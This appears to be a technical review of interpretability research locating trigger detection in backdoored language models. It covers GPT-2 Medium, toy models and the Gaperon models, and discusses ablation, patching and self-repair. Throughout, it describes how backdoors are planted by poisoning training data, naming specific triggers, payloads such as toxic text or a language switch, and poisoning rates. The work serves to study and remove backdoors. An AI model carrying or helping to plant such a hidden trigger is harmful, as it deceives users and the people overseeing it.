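# Early-Layer MLPs and Embeddings as the Location of Trigger Detection in Backdoored Language Models

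## Backdoored language models and the parts that could recognize a trigger

A backdoored language model behaves like any other until its input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger, and then it does something its users did not ask for. Attackers usually create the backdoor by adding passages to the training data that pair the trigger with the unwanted behavior, so the model learns to associate them. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) backdoored GPT-2 Medium, an early open model from OpenAI with 24 layers and 355 million parameters, to find out which of its parts produce the backdoor behavior.

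When the model is given a passage of fiction in which Arthur and a companion discuss the entrance to the underworld, it normally continues the story. If "albert and james" is inserted into the opening sentences, where the words make no sense, the continuation is much more likely to be abusive. The inserted phrase is the *trigger*, and the abuse is the *payload*. A *backdoor* is a behavior that someone trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input contains the trigger.

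Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) measures how strongly the payload appears when the input contains the trigger, and the accidental trigger rate (ATR) measures the same thing when it doesn't. For GPT-2 Medium, Lamparth and Reuel used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that each output was toxic, then averaged these probabilities. The ASR was 0.29 and the ATR was 0.03. Because these are average probabilities rather than counts of successes, an ASR of 0.29 could come from a minority of plainly toxic outputs or from many borderline ones, but the backdoor is fairly weak either way. Other researchers use the same terms for different quantities. In a 2026 post on six models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report ASR as a percentage for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, so their rates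 can't be compared directly with the 0.29.

Hughes and colleagues also point out that the definition of a backdoor is less strict than it seems. An ordinary model will answer in Spanish when a text is preceded by "Respond Spanish:", which is mechanically much like a backdoor. They exclude such cases because no malice is involved. The resemblance complicates the search for a backdoor, since a trigger may work through mechanisms that the model also needs for ordinary requests.

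Lamparth and Reuel also built much smaller toy models, which are easier to follow through the network. These have three layers and 338,000 parameters, and their training text is strings of emotionally loaded words with no grammar, in which each word is normally followed by another of the same sentiment. The trigger is the word "love", after which the strings turn negative. They measured the payload as the share of negative words among the model's ten highest-scoring next words. This share averaged 0.01 after two ordinary positive words (such as "happy good") and 0.35 after a positive word and the trigger ("happy love"). These figures are for the version with two sentiments; a second version adds neutral words.

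### From token to next-word scores

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first looks up each token of the input (a word or a piece of one) in a table. The token's entry, called its token embedding, is a vector, or list of numbers, that the model learned in training. Each embedding has 64 numbers in the toy models and 1,024 in GPT-2 Medium. The entry for "love" is the same whatever words surround it. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the input.

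The result is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer has an attention module followed by an MLP (the feed-forward module), and each module takes the stream as input and adds its output back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the modules so far.

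Attention combines several heads that work in parallel. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, simplified a little, one head adds to the stream at position *i* the quantity

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position *j*, $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies, and the weights $a_{ij}$ determine how much it copies from where. The sum stops at *i*. A token can therefore influence its own position and later ones, never earlier ones: in "happy love", the trigger changes nothing at the position of "happy".

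The MLP adds

$$g(x_i W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

with two more learned matrices and a nonlinear function *g* between them. Only $x_i$ appears in the formula. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, specifies that the MLP works on "each position separately and identically", and the division still stands in current models, as the formal account in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) confirms. Whatever an MLP computes about a neighboring word, attention must have brought over first. Ferrando and colleagues pass on a common reading of the two matrices: each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ acts as a pattern detector, and the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$ is what the module adds to the stream when the pattern is there. On that reading an MLP is a natural place to look for something that recognizes a trigger.

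After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each module adds its output to the stream, so each score is a sum with one term per module and one for the embedding. A module can therefore affect the next token directly, by raising or lowering scores through its own term, or indirectly, by changing what later modules compute.

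In the toy input "happy love", the trigger is at the final position, where the model computes its scores, so no information about it has to move between positions. In the GPT-2 Medium training passages, the trigger phrase comes a sentence or more before the abuse, so some attention head has to move information about the trigger to later positions. Because the toy task requires less of this than a realistic backdoor does, a toy result in favor of MLPs is somewhat weaker evidence about realistic backdoors.

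### Detection, propagation and readout

A backdoored model turns a trigger into a payload in three steps. *Detection* recognizes that the trigger is present, *propagation* carries that signal through the layers, and *readout* turns it into the payload. One module could perform more than one of these steps, but in the best-mapped case so far, they happen in different parts of the network.

Gaperon-8B is a French-English model with 32 layers. Its developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, so that three Latin words, nine tokens in all, switch the output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the switch from input to output, counting layers from 0. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger information into the last position. From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal is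 present in the residual stream, but no single module does anything constructive with it. The final MLP, in layer 31, converts it into higher scores for French words. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream until a later module removes it, so the signal may pass through the middle layers without any module acting on it.

The last MLP is also the most important single module in the circuit, by Kulumba and colleagues' measure. They ran the model on inputs with a ruined trigger, copied in the module's output from a run with the real trigger, and recovered about 62 percent of the preference for French. But the last MLP is a readout module. The model had assembled the trigger 24 layers earlier, and the same MLP handles ordinary French in the same way. Ranking modules by importance alone would therefore miss where the model detects the trigger.

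A module can also be necessary because the model needs it to produce language at all. When Lamparth and Reuel disabled either module in the first layer of GPT-2 Medium, the model stopped producing coherent language, which makes any drop in toxicity hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a caution from the methods literature that applies to both cases. Copying activations between runs gives evidence that a component contributes under a particular set-up, but it does not explain the model's algorithm.

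A module counts as a trigger detector only if its output differs between the trigger and near misses, and no earlier module's output already does. Without near misses, a module that responds to rare words in general, or to Latin, could be mistaken for a detector. Kulumba and colleagues used the nine trigger tokens in random order as a control. The model preferred French on 98 percent of prompts with the real trigger and 12 percent with the scrambled one, so some part of the network is sensitive to token order, and a candidate detector should be too.

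### Why early layers are a plausible place

A one-token trigger such as "Love" has its own embedding, which differs from every other word's before the first layer runs, and fine-tuning on poisoned text can move it further from the others. The first MLP therefore already receives enough information to recognize the trigger.

The trigger "Albert and james" takes up at least three tokens, each of which also appears in harmless text, and no single position represents the whole phrase until attention has combined them. Models face the same problem with ordinary words, because the tokenizer splits many of them into pieces, which are combined mostly in the early layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) treats this process, called "detokenization", as the first stage of a model's processing, and finds that attention concentrates more on the few preceding tokens in early layers than in later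 ones. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings of individual neurons that respond to one such word, for example "Libertarian" when it is split into "Libert" and "arian". A trigger detector would respond to a multi-token trigger in the same way.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) makes it fairly clear how the two kinds of module share the task for words. Busigin and Pinter took words that Llama 2 7B (32 layers, counted from 0) normally receives whole, fed them in as two pieces, and checked whether the model rebuilt the whole word's representation at the second piece. Some splits worked ("po" plus "or" produced a good representation of "poor") and others failed, so they copied activations from the successful splits into the failed ones.

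- In pairs of words with different first pieces and the same second piece, copying the output of layer 1's attention closed 53 percent of the gap between failure and success.
- In pairs with the same first piece and different second pieces, the same copy closed 1 percent, while copying the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53 percent.

Attention brings in the missing piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. Busigin and Pinter found this division of labor in all twelve models they tested, with the work concentrated in the first 6 to 30 percent of layers.

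Results for split words may not apply to triggers. A trigger phrase starts out as an ordinary sequence of words, and training on poisoned text has to turn it into a unit. In ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" compared with "a cat", layer 1's attention mattered about an eighth as much as it did for split words. Models with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2, also took 5 to 10 layers to combine the pieces of a word, while newer designs took 1 to 5. If trigger phrases take as many layers as words, GPT-2 Medium may not finish combining "albert and james" until some way past its first few layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from the Gaperon models, where it found that information about the Latin trigger comes together between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the network.

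All of this concerns triggers that are fixed strings. If the trigger is a topic or a situation, the model has to determine what the text is about before it can recognize the trigger, and there is no obvious reason to expect that to finish within the first quarter of the layers.

### What the 2023 claim says

Lamparth and Reuel concluded that early-layer MLPs, in combination with the token embeddings, are the most important modules for the backdoor mechanism. They based this on three-layer toy models and GPT-2 Medium, each fine-tuned to produce negative or toxic text after a fixed trigger.

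Being "most important for the mechanism" does not necessarily mean that a component detects the trigger, as the last MLP of Gaperon-8B shows. Lamparth and Reuel call their own results "compelling and empirical, but not necessary and sufficient". The sentence also combines three separate claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

The first claim is that trigger detection happens in early layers rather than late ones. Testing this requires applying the same intervention to the same kind of module at every layer. GPT-2 Medium has enough layers (24) to compare early and late ones, but a three-layer model hardly does, since its first layer is a third of the network.

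The second statement is that these modules are MLPs rather than attention layers. Testing it requires comparing an MLP with the attention layer at the same depth, which is difficult because the MLP's input includes whatever that attention layer has added. Disabling the attention layer therefore removes part of the MLP's input, so the damage does not show which of the two recognized the trigger. Busigin and Pinter's word pairs avoid this problem by holding one piece of the input fixed. A backdoor could well satisfy the first statement but not the second, since attention heads do most of the early gathering of the trigger in Gaperon-8B.

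The third is that the embeddings play a part in recognizing the trigger. Experiments on the layers alone can't settle this. To test it, researchers can change the trigger's entries in the embedding table while leaving every layer unchanged, or freeze those entries during fine-tuning and measure how strong a backdoor the layers can learn on their own.

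## Removing one module at a time to see where the backdoor fails

The most direct way to test whether a backdoor depends on a module is to disable the module and see if the trigger still works. Lamparth and Reuel did this for the attention layers and MLPs one at a time, so they could compare early and late layers, as their first claim requires. These tests are their main evidence on where the backdoor is located in GPT-2 Medium. They checked the results by freezing modules during fine-tuning and by rebuilding MLPs as low-rank matrices. They report activation patching only for the toy models, where it was inconclusive.

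### The models and the poisoned data

Each toy model has three layers with four attention heads each. Lamparth and Reuel trained each model from scratch for 20 passes through a set of clean word strings, with a vocabulary of 250 words per sentiment. They then trained it for 12 passes through a set in which 3 percent of the strings were poisoned. The trigger, "love", is a positive word, and "luck" follows it in one of the clean strings they print. The model may therefore learn two continuations for the same word, which could be why the backdoor is weak.

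In the version with three sentiments, the trigger works better after a neutral word than after a positive one. The share of negative words among the top ten is 0.38 after a neutral word and 0.23 after a positive one. Each score is an average over 50 two-word inputs.

The researchers fine-tuned the published GPT-2 Medium model for three passes over paragraphs from a collection of books. In 3 percent of the paragraphs, they inserted "albert and james" at a random point in the first two sentences and replaced a later sentence with a short, severely toxic comment from a public data set.

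They scored the result on short prompts with and without the trigger phrase. The ASR of 0.29 and the ATR of 0.03 differ by only 0.26, a small range for comparing the effects of 48 different modules. They also recorded the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts held-out text. It was 3.35 for the original model and 3.25 after the poisoned fine-tuning.

### Replacing a module's output with its average

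Mean ablation leaves the module in place but replaces its output with a constant:

$$f(h) \;\rightarrow\; \bar f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(h_n)$$

Here $h$ is the module's input on the triggered prompt, and $h_1, \dots, h_N$ are its inputs on a set of reference texts. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, the module's output no longer carries any information about the current prompt. All the other modules run as usual.

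Replacing the module's output with zeros would be simpler, but it can push later modules outside the range of inputs they normally handle, because they developed in a network where this module always adds something to the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation the more aggressive choice for this reason. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is also an arbitrary value, and there is no reason to think it is neutral for the model.

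The choice of reference texts affects what the test measures. Take two prompts that differ only in whether they contain the trigger. Let $a$ be one of the module's activations on the triggered prompt, $a'$ the same activation on the other prompt, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe any replacement value $v$ as a dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

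A dose of 1 changes nothing, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and a dose of −1 substitutes the activation from the other prompt. Ahmad and colleagues developed the scale for pairs of true and false statements, but it works equally well for triggers. Lamparth and Reuel averaged activations over texts without the trigger, so their dose should usually be closer to −1 than to 0. Later modules then receive roughly what this module would have added without the trigger, which makes the average a sensible choice when looking for a detector.

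However, their reference texts included toxic passages as well as harmless ones, so replacing a module's output with its average over those texts also removes whatever the module contributes to the tone. A drop in toxicity therefore doesn't show whether the module was recognizing the trigger or helping to produce toxic words.

For GPT-2 Medium, the average module output comes from the ninth token of each text. An early module's output probably varies somewhat with position because GPT-2 uses position vectors, so a constant from the ninth token may fit less well at other positions.

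Even a well-chosen average does some damage of its own. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the model needed, from spoofing, the confusion that the replacement value causes in later modules, for example by conflicting with what they receive from elsewhere. To minimize spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that harms the model least. They tested this on GPT-2 Small (12 layers), using sentences that the model has to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the minimal effect was 33 percent of the mean-ablation effect and 11 percent of the zero-ablation effect. About two thirds of a typical mean-ablation effect in that task was therefore spoofing.

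Li and Janson compared the component rankings from mean and zero ablation with those from a more careful method, which takes its replacement values from matched prompts with different names. The rank correlation was 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. If backdoors behave similarly, mean ablation ranks modules by importance more reliably than it measures how much each one matters.

### All three MLPs are necessary in the toy models

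The table gives the share of negative words among the ten highest-scoring next words after a positive word and the trigger, with one module removed at a time.

| Module removed from | Attention, two sentiments | MLP, two sentiments | Attention, three sentiments | MLP, three sentiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Layer 2 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Layer 3 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
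| Nothing removed | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Removing any MLP eliminates the payload, and Lamparth and Reuel conclude that MLPs are essential to the backdoor. But the toy-model results don't support the claim about *early* MLPs, because removing the layer 3 MLP, the last module in the network, has exactly the same effect as removing the first MLP.

Removing attention gives less consistent results. Removing it from layer 1 makes the output incoherent, so the scores of zero there mean little. Removing it from layer 2 strengthens the payload in both models, which suggests that attention in that layer normally makes negative words less likely. Removing it from layer 3 cuts the score from 0.35 to 0.08 in one model and raises it from 0.23 to 0.50 in the other. The two models differ mainly in whether the vocabulary includes neutral words. Since Lamparth and Reuel report only one model of each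 kind, the reversal could come from the neutral words or from chance in training.

A score of 0.00 is also ambiguous, because a model would score zero whether it no longer recognized "love" or could no longer produce negative words at all. Running the ablated model on two negative words would distinguish these cases, since a model that had lost only its ability to recognize the trigger would still continue with negative words. The published ablation results cover only inputs that contain the trigger.

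### Which words each module favors

The logit lens shows which words a module favors without removing it. It takes the matrix that turns the final residual stream into next-word scores, called the unembedding $W_U$, and applies it to the stream at an earlier layer, or to the output of a single module:

$$\text{scores} = f(h)\, W_U$$

Applied to a single module, the lens gives the term that the module adds to the final scores, apart from a rescaling step. Lamparth and Reuel used the lens on the toy model with three sentiments. The table shows the share of negative words among the ten words each module scores highest, first at the ordinary positive word and then at the trigger that follows it.

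| Module | At the positive word | At the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention heads | 0.10 to 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Layer 1 MLP | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Layer 2 attention heads | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Layer 2 MLP | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Layer 3 attention heads | 0.00 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| Layer 3 MLP | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Whole model | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The first MLP stands out because its top ten tokens are all negative at the trigger, compared with about a quarter at the ordinary positive word. No attention head changes nearly as much. We would expect this if the MLP detected the trigger, but it may only be amplifying a difference that fine-tuning already put into the embedding of "love".

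The second MLP favors only positive words, yet removing it eliminates the negative ones, probably because the third MLP depends on its output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses *direct effect* for a module's own contribution to the scores and *total effect* for everything that changes when the module is removed. The logit lens estimates only the direct effect. In a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The lens would therefore reveal little about early layers in a deep model, and Lamparth and Reuel report it only for the toy models.

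Counting a module's top-scoring words also ignores the size of the scores. A module could score ten negative words highest and still add so little to the residual stream that the model's next-word prediction hardly changes.

### GPT-2 Medium, layer by layer

The table shows GPT-2 Medium's attack success rate (ASR) after removing one module at a time from the first eight of its 24 layers, numbered from 1. With nothing removed, the ASR is 0.29.

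| Layer | Attention removed | MLP removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Layer 1 has the largest drops and the least informative ones, because removing either of its modules makes the output incoherent.

Layers 2, 3 and 4 provide the best evidence that MLPs matter more than attention. Removing the MLP from one of these layers lowers the ASR to between 0.13 and 0.19, whereas removing the attention module leaves it at 0.25 or 0.26. In layer 5, removing either module has no effect. Removing the MLP in layer 6 lowers the ASR to 0.13, as much as removing the one in layer 3. In layers 7 and 8, removing either module has a similarly small effect. Lamparth and Reuel give no figures for layers 9 to 24, but say that removing modules there had no significant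 impact.

The important MLPs are therefore early but not all consecutive. If each MLP needed the trigger signal from the one before it, removing the MLP in layer 5 should also have hurt the backdoor. It seems more likely that several MLPs add to the signal separately and that the one in layer 5 adds little. Layer 6 is exactly a quarter of the way through the network, so it barely counts as early. It is still a plausible depth for part of the trigger detection, since models like GPT-2 needed 5 to 10 layers to combine the pieces of a word in Busigin and Pinter's tests.

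Outside layer 1, no single removal comes close to eliminating the backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel therefore removed the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together, which lowered the ASR to 0.12, barely below the result of removing the layer 3 MLP alone. If the two MLPs contributed independently, their separate drops of 0.13 and 0.16 would add up to the full 0.29, but about 40 percent of the ASR remained. The two MLPs' roles must largely overlap, and other modules must be able to sustain the remaining ASR, with the MLPs in layers 4 and 6 as the obvious candidates. Lamparth and Reuel expected that removing more modules would weaken the backdoor further, but they stopped at two because their low-rank method could not rebuild more. They also report no joint removal of two late MLPs or two attention layers, which would show how much removing an arbitrary pair lowers the ASR.

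These figures have no error bars, and the small differences could be noise. If, for illustration, the test used 100 prompts and every output was either plainly toxic or plainly harmless, an ASR of 0.29 would have a standard error of about 0.045. The drops of 0.03 to 0.06 for most attention layers would then be indistinguishable from zero, and the drop of 0.10 for the layer 4 MLP would be doubtful. The drops of 0.16 for the MLPs in layers 3 and 6 would be nearly three times their standard error. More prompts, or less extreme probabilities, would make these estimates more precise, but would not show whether a second fine-tuning run with the data in a different order would put the backdoor in the same layers.

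### When the language breaks first

Every task depends on the first layer of a GPT-2 model. In experiments from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, dropping the first layer was catastrophic, and the model spread its predictions widely over the vocabulary. Dropping a middle layer had comparatively little effect.

The first MLP appears to complete the embedding of each token. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a test of this on GPT-2 Small that subtracts the token embedding from the residual stream immediately after the first MLP. The model's average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers evidently get a word's identity from the first MLP's output and don't need the original embedding. If the first MLP of GPT-2 Medium plays the same role, removing it takes away much of the information about which words are in the prompt, including "albert" and "james".

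The first MLP is also critical for tasks that have nothing to do with backdoors. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found that removing the first MLP of GPT-2 Small reversed the model's preference for the right name in the name-completion task, while removing any other single MLP made little difference. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports the same pattern after fine-tuning on the task, with either clean or deliberately corrupted data. One would therefore expect removing the first MLP of GPT-2 Medium to produce an ASR of 0.00, whether or not that MLP has any special role in the backdoor.

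The MLPs just after it raise a milder version of the problem, because they also process ordinary language. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) located a circuit in the early MLPs of GPT-2 Small and Medium that identifies whether a word is singular or plural. Removing this circuit destroyed the models' ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, while removing random circuits of the same size had no substantial effect.

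Busigin and Pinter's results suggest a more specific overlap. They zeroed the output of one MLP at a time in Llama 2 7B (32 layers, counted from 0) and measured the similarity between the representations of a split word and the intact word. Removing the MLP in layer 1 lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP. Removing an MLP beyond layer 3 had little effect. If the MLPs that assemble ordinary split words also assemble "albert and james", removing them would disable the trigger by disabling assembly in general. Those MLPs would still be where the model recognizes the trigger, but they would not be specific to the backdoor, and removing them would also damage the model's processing of ordinary text.

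Validation loss roughly measures how much a removal damages the model. Removing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together raised it from 3.25 to 3.34, which means that the model gave the correct next token about 9 percent less probability on average. This damage is modest, so a general collapse of language is unlikely to explain the drop in ASR. Lamparth and Reuel report only the ASR for the single removals, so we can't tell whether the layer 6 MLP is important to the backdoor or whether removing it just damages the model in general.

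### How other modules can hide a loss

Ablation can also make a module look less important than it is, because later modules sometimes compensate for its removal, an effect called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in their 7-billion-parameter model, using prompts that ask for a fact. When they disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the correct answer, and some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

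Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for individual attention heads in several models, including GPT-2 Medium, on ordinary text. They defined it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score when they disable the head, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score directly, and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one prompt to the next, and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed in the first place.

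Part of this self-repair comes from normalization. The model rescales the final residual stream to a standard size, so when removing a module shrinks the stream, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. On their account, nothing switches on when a module disappears. Some later components oppose the module's signal all the time, and removing the signal also removes the opposition. They describe the contribution of a later component $r$ to the answer as a straight line in the dose:

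$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

When $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component works against the signal. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The evidence comes mainly from a single task, judging statements true or false, so it is too early to say that this opposition explains self-repair in general. But opposition that is always present fits the toy models, where the second attention layer favors positive words and removing that layer strengthens the payload.

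None of these studies involved backdoors. If backdoored models also self-repair, this weakens the evidence about late layers more than early ones. A large drop after removing an early MLP shows that the rest of the model could not fully compensate. If removing modules in layers 9 to 24 causes no drop, those modules could be irrelevant to the backdoor, or others could have compensated for each loss. McGrath and colleagues found the strongest compensation in the middle of the network, which is where GPT-2 Medium's results stop showing a drop.

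Removing one module at a time can be misleading, as the name-completion task shows. In GPT-2 Small, no MLP after the first mattered much on its own, but removing all of them together reversed the model's preference about as strongly as removing the first. Some of GPT-2 Medium's later modules must help turn the trigger signal into toxic words, since the model computes its output from the last layer. In Gaperon-8B, the final MLP did most of this conversion. In GPT-2 Medium, it may be spread over so many modules that no single one is necessary. Removing groups of late modules would test this, but would also do more damage to the model's language.

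### Why a lower ASR is not enough

A low ASR means only that the payload has become rarer. The model may have stopped detecting the trigger, but it may also be producing nonsense, which a toxicity classifier would not normally flag, or hostile text that the classifier scores as mild.

Backdoors with a fixed output have a simpler version of the same problem. Suppose the trigger makes a model refuse every request with one particular sentence, and the test searches for that sentence. The test would count a model as cured if it refused in slightly different words. A better test checks whether the model answers the same prompt equally well with and without the trigger.

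The ATR is another reason for caution. When Lamparth and Reuel removed the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 of GPT-2 Medium, the ASR fell by 59 percent, from 0.29 to 0.12, and the ATR fell by about two thirds, from 0.03 to 0.01. The ATR values are so small that rounding alone could change the second percentage substantially. But both rates would fall by similar proportions if removing these MLPs made the model less toxic in general, with or without the trigger, and this is a real possibility because the reference texts contain toxic passages. One could test this by giving the ablated model prompts that contain abuse but no trigger. If it continues them as abusively as before, the two MLPs matter for the backdoor in particular. If its continuations are less abusive, at least part of the drop in ASR is unrelated to the trigger.

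## Swapping activations between triggered and untriggered runs

Activation patching is more selective than mean ablation, which removes everything a module contributes, whether or not it relates to the trigger. Researchers run the model on two nearly identical prompts, one with the trigger and one without, and copy an activation from one run into the other. If the output changes, the cause should be the difference between the prompts.

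### Restoring a signal and removing one

The procedure takes three runs:

1. The *triggered run* uses a prompt that contains the trigger, and the researchers save its activations.
2. The *baseline run* uses the same prompt with something else in place of the trigger.
3. The *patched run* repeats the baseline run, except that one activation takes the value it had in the triggered run. Later modules compute their outputs from it as usual.

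Most papers call the first run "clean" and the second "corrupt", which is confusing when the clean prompt is the one with the trigger.

For a backdoor that switches English to French, Kulumba and colleagues measured the output by its logit difference (LD), which is the average next-token score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English tokens. The effect of a patch is then a percentage:

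$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{baseline}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{baseline}}} \times 100$$

At 0 percent the patch has changed nothing, and at 100 percent it has restored the full preference for French.

In their model, the median LD was about +5.5 with the trigger. It was −0.9 when random noise replaced the trigger, and −2.4 when common English words did. Suppose that patching some module produces an LD of 3.07 (an invented figure). The recovery is

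$$\frac{3.07 + 0.9}{5.5 + 0.9} = 62\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{3.07 + 2.4}{5.5 + 2.4} = 69\%$$

depending on the baseline. In a real experiment, the patched output would change with the baseline too. If the patch raised the LD by the same 3.97 from either starting point, the recovery from the lower one would be only 50 percent. A recovery percentage therefore means little unless the baseline is known.

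These three runs restore a signal, so they test whether one activation is *sufficient* to bring the payload back. Copying an activation from the baseline run into the triggered run removes the signal, which tests whether the activation is *necessary*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that the two tests can give different results. Its example is a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later MLP neuron raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. Removing the output of either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. If the baseline prompt has two random words instead, restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

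Recognizing a trigger of several tokens is a similar task, because the model needs all the pieces. Restoring one module at a time therefore tends to miss early detectors and pick out late modules, whose saved outputs already include the results of earlier processing of the trigger. Removal can miss modules that can substitute for each other, even though restoring any one of them would show its effect.

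### The attempt on the toy models

Lamparth and Reuel call the method causal patching and used it to remove the signal from the toy model with three sentiments. They ran the model on a positive word followed by the trigger, and replaced one module's output at each position with its average over inputs of two ordinary positive words. Without any replacement, the share of negative words in the top ten was 0.23. It fell to 0.03 when they patched the first MLP, to 0.01 for the third MLP, and to 0.00 for the second MLP and each of the three attention modules.

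They called this result inconclusive and suspected that the inserted activations disrupted the model too much. They still saw a hint that the first and third MLPs were important. But those are the only two modules whose replacement left any negative words, so the figures, if they mean anything, suggest that these two mattered less than the others.

Mean ablation of the attention in layer 2 or 3, by contrast, had strengthened the payload in the same model. The likely reason is that the reference texts for mean ablation included negative words, while the patches came from purely positive inputs. At an ordinary positive word, the attention heads in layers 2 and 3 favor positive words almost exclusively. Inserting their outputs therefore probably pushes the model toward positive words, in addition to removing whatever the heads had picked up from the trigger.

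Counting words in a top ten makes the problem worse. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against such all-or-nothing measures for exploratory work, because they miss a large effect that falls just short of the threshold but fully count a small one that crosses it. At 0.23, only about two of the ten words were negative, and a modest shift in the scores could push both out of the top ten. The difference between the average scores of negative and positive words would have shown partial effects.

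Restoring the signal would also have been more informative here. Nearly every module in a three-layer network may be necessary, so it is not surprising that removing any of them breaks the backdoor. One could run the model on "happy good" and copy in one module's output from "happy love". If the first MLP's output alone made the model produce the negative words, the model would have to recognize the trigger no later than that MLP. Lamparth and Reuel report no test of this kind.

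### The Gaperon models and their triggers

Patching has worked much better on the Gaperon models. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun et al., 2025) describes three sizes, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and 16, 32 and 40 layers, respectively. Each model has one Latin trigger for French and another for German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) gives the French trigger as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". The tokenizer splits each word into three tokens.

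For each trigger, Godey and colleagues scattered 25,600 poisoned passages through the pre-training data, each an English text that switches to the other language after the trigger. Each passage appeared only once in training, which for the 8-billion-parameter model covered 4 trillion tokens. The French trigger still worked 98.9 percent of the time in that model on 1,000 new documents, compared with 91.2 percent in the smallest model and 99.3 percent in the largest.

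French made up between 24 and 39 percent of the training text, so the models could already write it well and the backdoor only had to select that ability. German made up less than 1 percent, and the results for the German trigger were so noisy that Kulumba and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

### How the trigger becomes French in Gaperon-8B

Kulumba and colleagues put the trigger at the end of 100 English prompts, so the model predicted the next token from the position of the trigger's last token. For the baseline, they replaced the embeddings of the nine trigger tokens with Gaussian noise (random numbers on the scale of real embeddings) and averaged over five draws. They number the layers from 0 to 31.

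To find out when the trigger information reaches the last position, they restored the whole residual stream at that position, one layer at a time. Recovery was low in the first few layers and rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. When they restored the stream at all nine trigger positions, recovery was about 100 percent from layer 0 onward. The embeddings therefore contain all the information the model needs, but the early layers have to bring it together in one place through attention, the only component that can move information between positions.

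The researchers then restored the outputs of the 128 attention heads in layers 3 to 6, one head at a time. No head recovered more than about 3 percent, and the ten strongest recovered 20 to 25 percent in total. The effects vanished when the trigger tokens were scrambled, so these heads respond to more than the presence of Latin. But restoring single heads misses most of the gathering, as one would expect if the model needs many heads at once.

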